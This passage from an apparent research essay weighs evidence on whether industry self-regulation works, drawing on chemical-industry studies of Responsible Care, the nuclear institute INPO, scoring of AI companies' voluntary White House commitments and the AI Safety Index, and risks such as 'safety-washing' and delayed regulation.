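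Interviews can uncover reasons that never appear in published documents. Asking an engineer what evidence they had when they postponed a release is better than asking whether the consortium was useful, which is likely to get a polite yes. Former employees and people at non-member companies have less reason to be polite. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a good model, Kogen's study of an index that ranks technology companies on users' rights. Kogen interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and reviewed the ranking organisation's internal documents.

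### What happened in the chemical industry

The best evidence on industry self-regulation comes from Responsible Care, a programme of the main US chemical trade association. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The association created Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to take part. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress.

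King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used data from the EPA's register of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Without this adjustment for size and business, a large synthetic fibre plant would look worse than a small industrial gas plant, however well each was run.

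Companies with dirtier facilities than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could have missed a real effect. The study therefore provides no evidence that the program sped up improvement and only weak evidence that it slowed it.

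Looking at members alone would have been misleading. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, which the association could truthfully have presented as progress under Responsible Care. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public scrutiny towards non-members. If so, it reduced pollution among non-members, and comparing members with them would make the programme look less effective than it was.

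Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem of who joins by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft gives a hypothetical example in which local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes it cheaper for Dow to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then also becomes a member, for a reason unrelated to its own pollution, so changes in its pollution are better evidence of the programme's effect. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

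A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase would cancel about four years of progress. An earlier draft of the study, which covered 2,735 plants, found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and found increases of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither the study nor its draft found that membership reduced pollution on average.

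The evidence on accidents is more encouraging. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. Members had significantly fewer work-related accidents, according to the summary in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). This second paper found no such advantage between 1995 and 2010, so either the benefit was limited to the early years or other companies had caught up. Accidents probably responded better than pollution because an explosion is expensive for the company itself, while the neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution.

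### Did outside certification help?

Campaigners had long suspected that some members ignored the codes. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a US advocacy organisation, called 192 facilities in the programme and asked nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When it repeated the exercise in 1998, only 25% of facilities were willing and able to share the information, even though the association had introduced peer reviews two years earlier. Anyone can run this kind of test on a consortium whose members promise to disclose something.

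From 2005, members had to get certified by an independent third party, with the first round due by the end of 2007 and renewal every three years. This allows another comparison of members with non-members, before and after the rule. The published version of Li, Khanna and Vidovic's study, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants.

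An earlier draft of the emissions study seems to have been more favourable, because Li and her co-authors cited it in 2014 as evidence that members cut pollution more after certification. That claim is worth checking against the published version.

Certification may still have helped despite these results. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could easily go undetected. Li and colleagues also cite studies in which facilities with ISO 14001, an international certificate for environmental management, improved their performance. But companies choose whether to seek that certificate, and those that applied may already have been improving.

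### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US operators founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, is the most hopeful precedent. According to King and Lenox, Joseph Rees studied INPO in detail and concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO twice gave its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

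| | Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Self-assessment, with outside certification from 2005 | INPO assesses operators | No published programme |
| Sanction | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Disclosure to a regulator that can shut a plant | None published |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Not required to enforce the codes | The NRC | None |

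A company that neglects a code still benefits from the reputation that other members earn by following it. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, identified this sort of collective action problem in Responsible Care early on. Sanctions can reduce the problem, but a trade association is badly placed to impose them, partly because antitrust law often limits penalties among competitors. King and Lenox therefore suggest that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to be fair and close enough to know what a company is doing. The certification results fit this idea loosely, because Responsible Care had outside certifiers by 2005 but they had no power to close a plant.

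INPO, however, is weaker evidence than the chemical studies. Rees had no non-members to compare with INPO's members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to adopt such a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. Three Mile Island also led the NRC to tighten its own rules, so operators might have become safer without INPO.

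Cooperation was also easier in the nuclear industry. INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, and government regulation reduced the economic competition between them. The Frontier Model Forum is small too, but its members compete fiercely, and a company can lose customers to another if a safeguard delays its model.

### The White House commitments

The evidence on AI companies is much thinner. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects including safety testing, information sharing and security. Wang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

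The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. If scores were unrelated to membership, the chance of members taking all six top places would be about 1 in 8,000, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap, though several other explanations remain.

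The scoring is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues awarded one of the 30 points, for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, largely on the basis of Forum membership. But removing that indicator would narrow the gap only from 34 percentage points to 32, with members averaging 73.6% and the others 41.7%.

Selection matters much more, because all six members were among the first seven companies to sign the commitments, in the same month that four of them founded the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, but one small company's score isn't enough to estimate how the members would have done without the Forum. As with SaferAI's scores, the size of the member companies may also explain part of the gap. Because Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, an evaluator can't subtract an earlier score to remove such differences.

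Companies scored lowest on average for securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Wang and colleagues give this average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The figures differ because the paper lists Palantir among the companies with zero in one place and gives it full marks in another. Forum members averaged 44%, although Meta scored zero. Companies also did badly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws (34%) and on attacking their own systems to find weaknesses (35%).

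A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and secrecy is easiest to justify on security. Still, at least one company disclosed enough to earn each security point, so the others could probably disclose more.

High scores need checking as well. Companies averaged 92% on marking the origin of audio and images, but many got full marks because they don't make models that produce either. Among the eight that do, the average was 84%. Six of the eight sit on C2PA's steering committee. The other two are Apple, which scored zero, and Stability AI, which scored 75%. Two companies are too few for a useful comparison, and the indicators don't measure whether a label is still attached on the platforms where people see the images.

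Asking the companies hasn't settled the question either. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä contacted the first seven signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. She found evidence of technical measures such as watermarking, but less progress on sharing information and reporting to the public. She asked what the companies had done, which doesn't establish what they would have done without the commitments or the Forum.

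### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index looks more promising for measuring change because the institute grades companies repeatedly. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Forum member | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
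|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The four graded members average 2.07, and the five graded non-members average 0.64. The institute didn't grade Amazon or Microsoft. It gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text.

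Applying difference-in-differences to the letter grades can't measure the effect of joining the Forum, because all four members had joined by May 2024, before either edition came out. Converted to numbers, the members' average stayed at 1.9, while the average of the four non-members graded in both editions fell from 0.9 to 0.35, a difference of about 0.6 of a grade point in the members' favour.

Even as a measure of recent change, the 0.6 is unreliable. An F counts as zero, which exaggerates xAI's fall, because its score of 0.65 was just short of a D-. The institute had also added two indicators, on military use and on how companies handle serious incidents. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. New American and European laws were also approaching, and they affected companies differently depending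 on the country.

The index partly reflects what the institute thinks companies should support. For example, one indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. An evaluator who disagrees with that policy could ignore the indicator, but couldn't simply subtract it from the total, because the experts weigh the indicators as they see fit.

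The index's written findings are more informative about the Forum than its grades are. All four members in the index have weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if they approach dangerous limits, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Membership evidently didn't prevent this, though the companies might have retreated sooner without it. A consortium should be useful to a company that fears losing ground by pausing alone, if antitrust law allows the consortium to help.

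Future editions could provide better evidence. If xAI joined the Forum, for example, an evaluator could use its scores from several earlier editions as a baseline and compare its later progress with that of companies that stayed outside. A single case would prove little, but it would be more informative than today's gap in scores between members and non-members.

### Could a consortium make things worse?

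Membership can reassure people who ought to be worried. When every member follows the same code on paper, outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and that this spillover decreased after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. Responsible Care seems to have repaired the industry's reputation even though members didn't cut pollution faster. Some of the reassurance may have been deserved, because members did improve on accidents at first.

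AI companies have made generous claims about themselves. Meta said it had met the White House commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues did not accept this because anyone could already read the material. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers warned of "safety-washing", or promoting a product as safer when it differs only marginally on the largest risks. None of this shows that a consortium has made an official or a buyer less careful. Researchers could test this by giving officials the same file on an AI product, mentioning the developer's Forum membership to only half of them, and asking what further tests they would require.

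A second possible harm is that voluntary work delays regulation. The chemical association began in the 19th century to protect its members from damaging government rules. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Givel, who used the association's once-confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If that was the aim, the effort had limited success. The US workplace safety regulator introduced a new standard for preventing chemical accidents in 1992, and by 2002 the association recognised that regulation had caught up with its own requirements, according to Li and colleagues.

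AI consortia haven't stopped regulation either. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed AI laws since the Forum began, though it is hard to rule out that those laws would have come sooner or been stricter without the consortia. An evaluator can search hearing transcripts and government assessments for officials who cite a consortium's work as a reason not to legislate. Voluntary promises can also outlast official rules, as the White House commitments did when the next president rescinded the executive order on AI that followed them.

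Consortia may also put smaller rivals at a disadvantage, as Aidan Gomez of Cohere fears. They could do this by applying the same requirements to every kind of company. The White House commitments asked all 16 signatories to protect model weights, although some largely don't develop models. A buyer who compared suppliers by their total scores would penalise such a company for failing to protect model weights it doesn't have.

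The chemical industry studies give little evidence that Responsible Care shut companies out. Its members tended to be larger and better known, but only about a tenth of the companies in King and Lenox's sample belonged, and the others improved at least as fast. Outsiders can also follow the Forum's guides without joining. Exclusion is a greater risk when a contract, licence or insurance policy depends on membership, so an evaluator should search public tenders for such conditions and ask rejected applicants what reasons they were given. Buyers can require suppliers to meet a consortium's standard without requiring them to join.
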